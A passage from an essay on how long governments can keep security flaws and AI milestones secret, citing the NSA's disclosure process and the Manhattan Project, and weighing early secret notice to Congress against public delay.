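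Soghoian also asks whether the NSA had already found the weaknesses and kept them for spying. There is no public evidence that it had. But a state program that discovered such a flaw could use it against foreign governments, and officials would have a reason to postpone disclosure for as long as the flaw remained usable.

Several US agencies jointly decide whether to report a software flaw or keep it for spying, and every year they must reconsider the flaws they have kept. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws this way, 10 of which it had considered in earlier years. Repeated review can therefore lead to the disclosure of some flaws that were kept secret after the first review. The government did not reveal how many flaws it was still keeping. Soghoian thinks the process is tilted toward secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

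### News that comes too late

Opponents of delay can object that the public will learn what the government has done only when it is too late to undo it. In June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited land before using it on a city. Their report stayed secret until 1946. Public debate might not have changed Truman's mind, but the Smyth Report, the government's public account of the bomb project, came out six days after Hiroshima, too late for debate to influence his decision.

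AI could make this worse because important steps may follow each other quickly. If the research system needed four months to design its successor, then with a seven-month delay the public would learn about the first system when the second was already three months old and perhaps working on a third. The same delay would keep a milestone reached in September of an election year secret until after the vote.

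Defenders of delay reply that legislators can act for the public in the meantime. If legislators get a secret notice within days, they can question officials, set conditions or refuse funding while the decision is still open. In the model, this would lower a, the monthly harm from silence. If a fell from 5 to 2, the best public delay would rise from about 7 months to 13 when τ is 6, and from zero to about 18 months when τ is 24. People who want long public secrecy therefore have a reason to support early notice to Congress.

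The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the notice. Notifying eight leaders who can't consult anyone would lower a by very little, and notifying a committee with technical staff would lower it by more. Even a well-informed committee needs time, so a law could bar officials from deploying a system until some weeks after notifying the committee, except in emergencies. Unless it also covered training, the law would not stop a program from training the next system in the laboratory.

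A known publication date might also change how the committee behaves. Senator Rockefeller kept a written copy of his doubts about warrantless surveillance in a sealed envelope, and no rule set a date for opening it. If the program had been due to become public in 18 months, he and the other leaders would have known that anyone who asked no questions would have to explain why.
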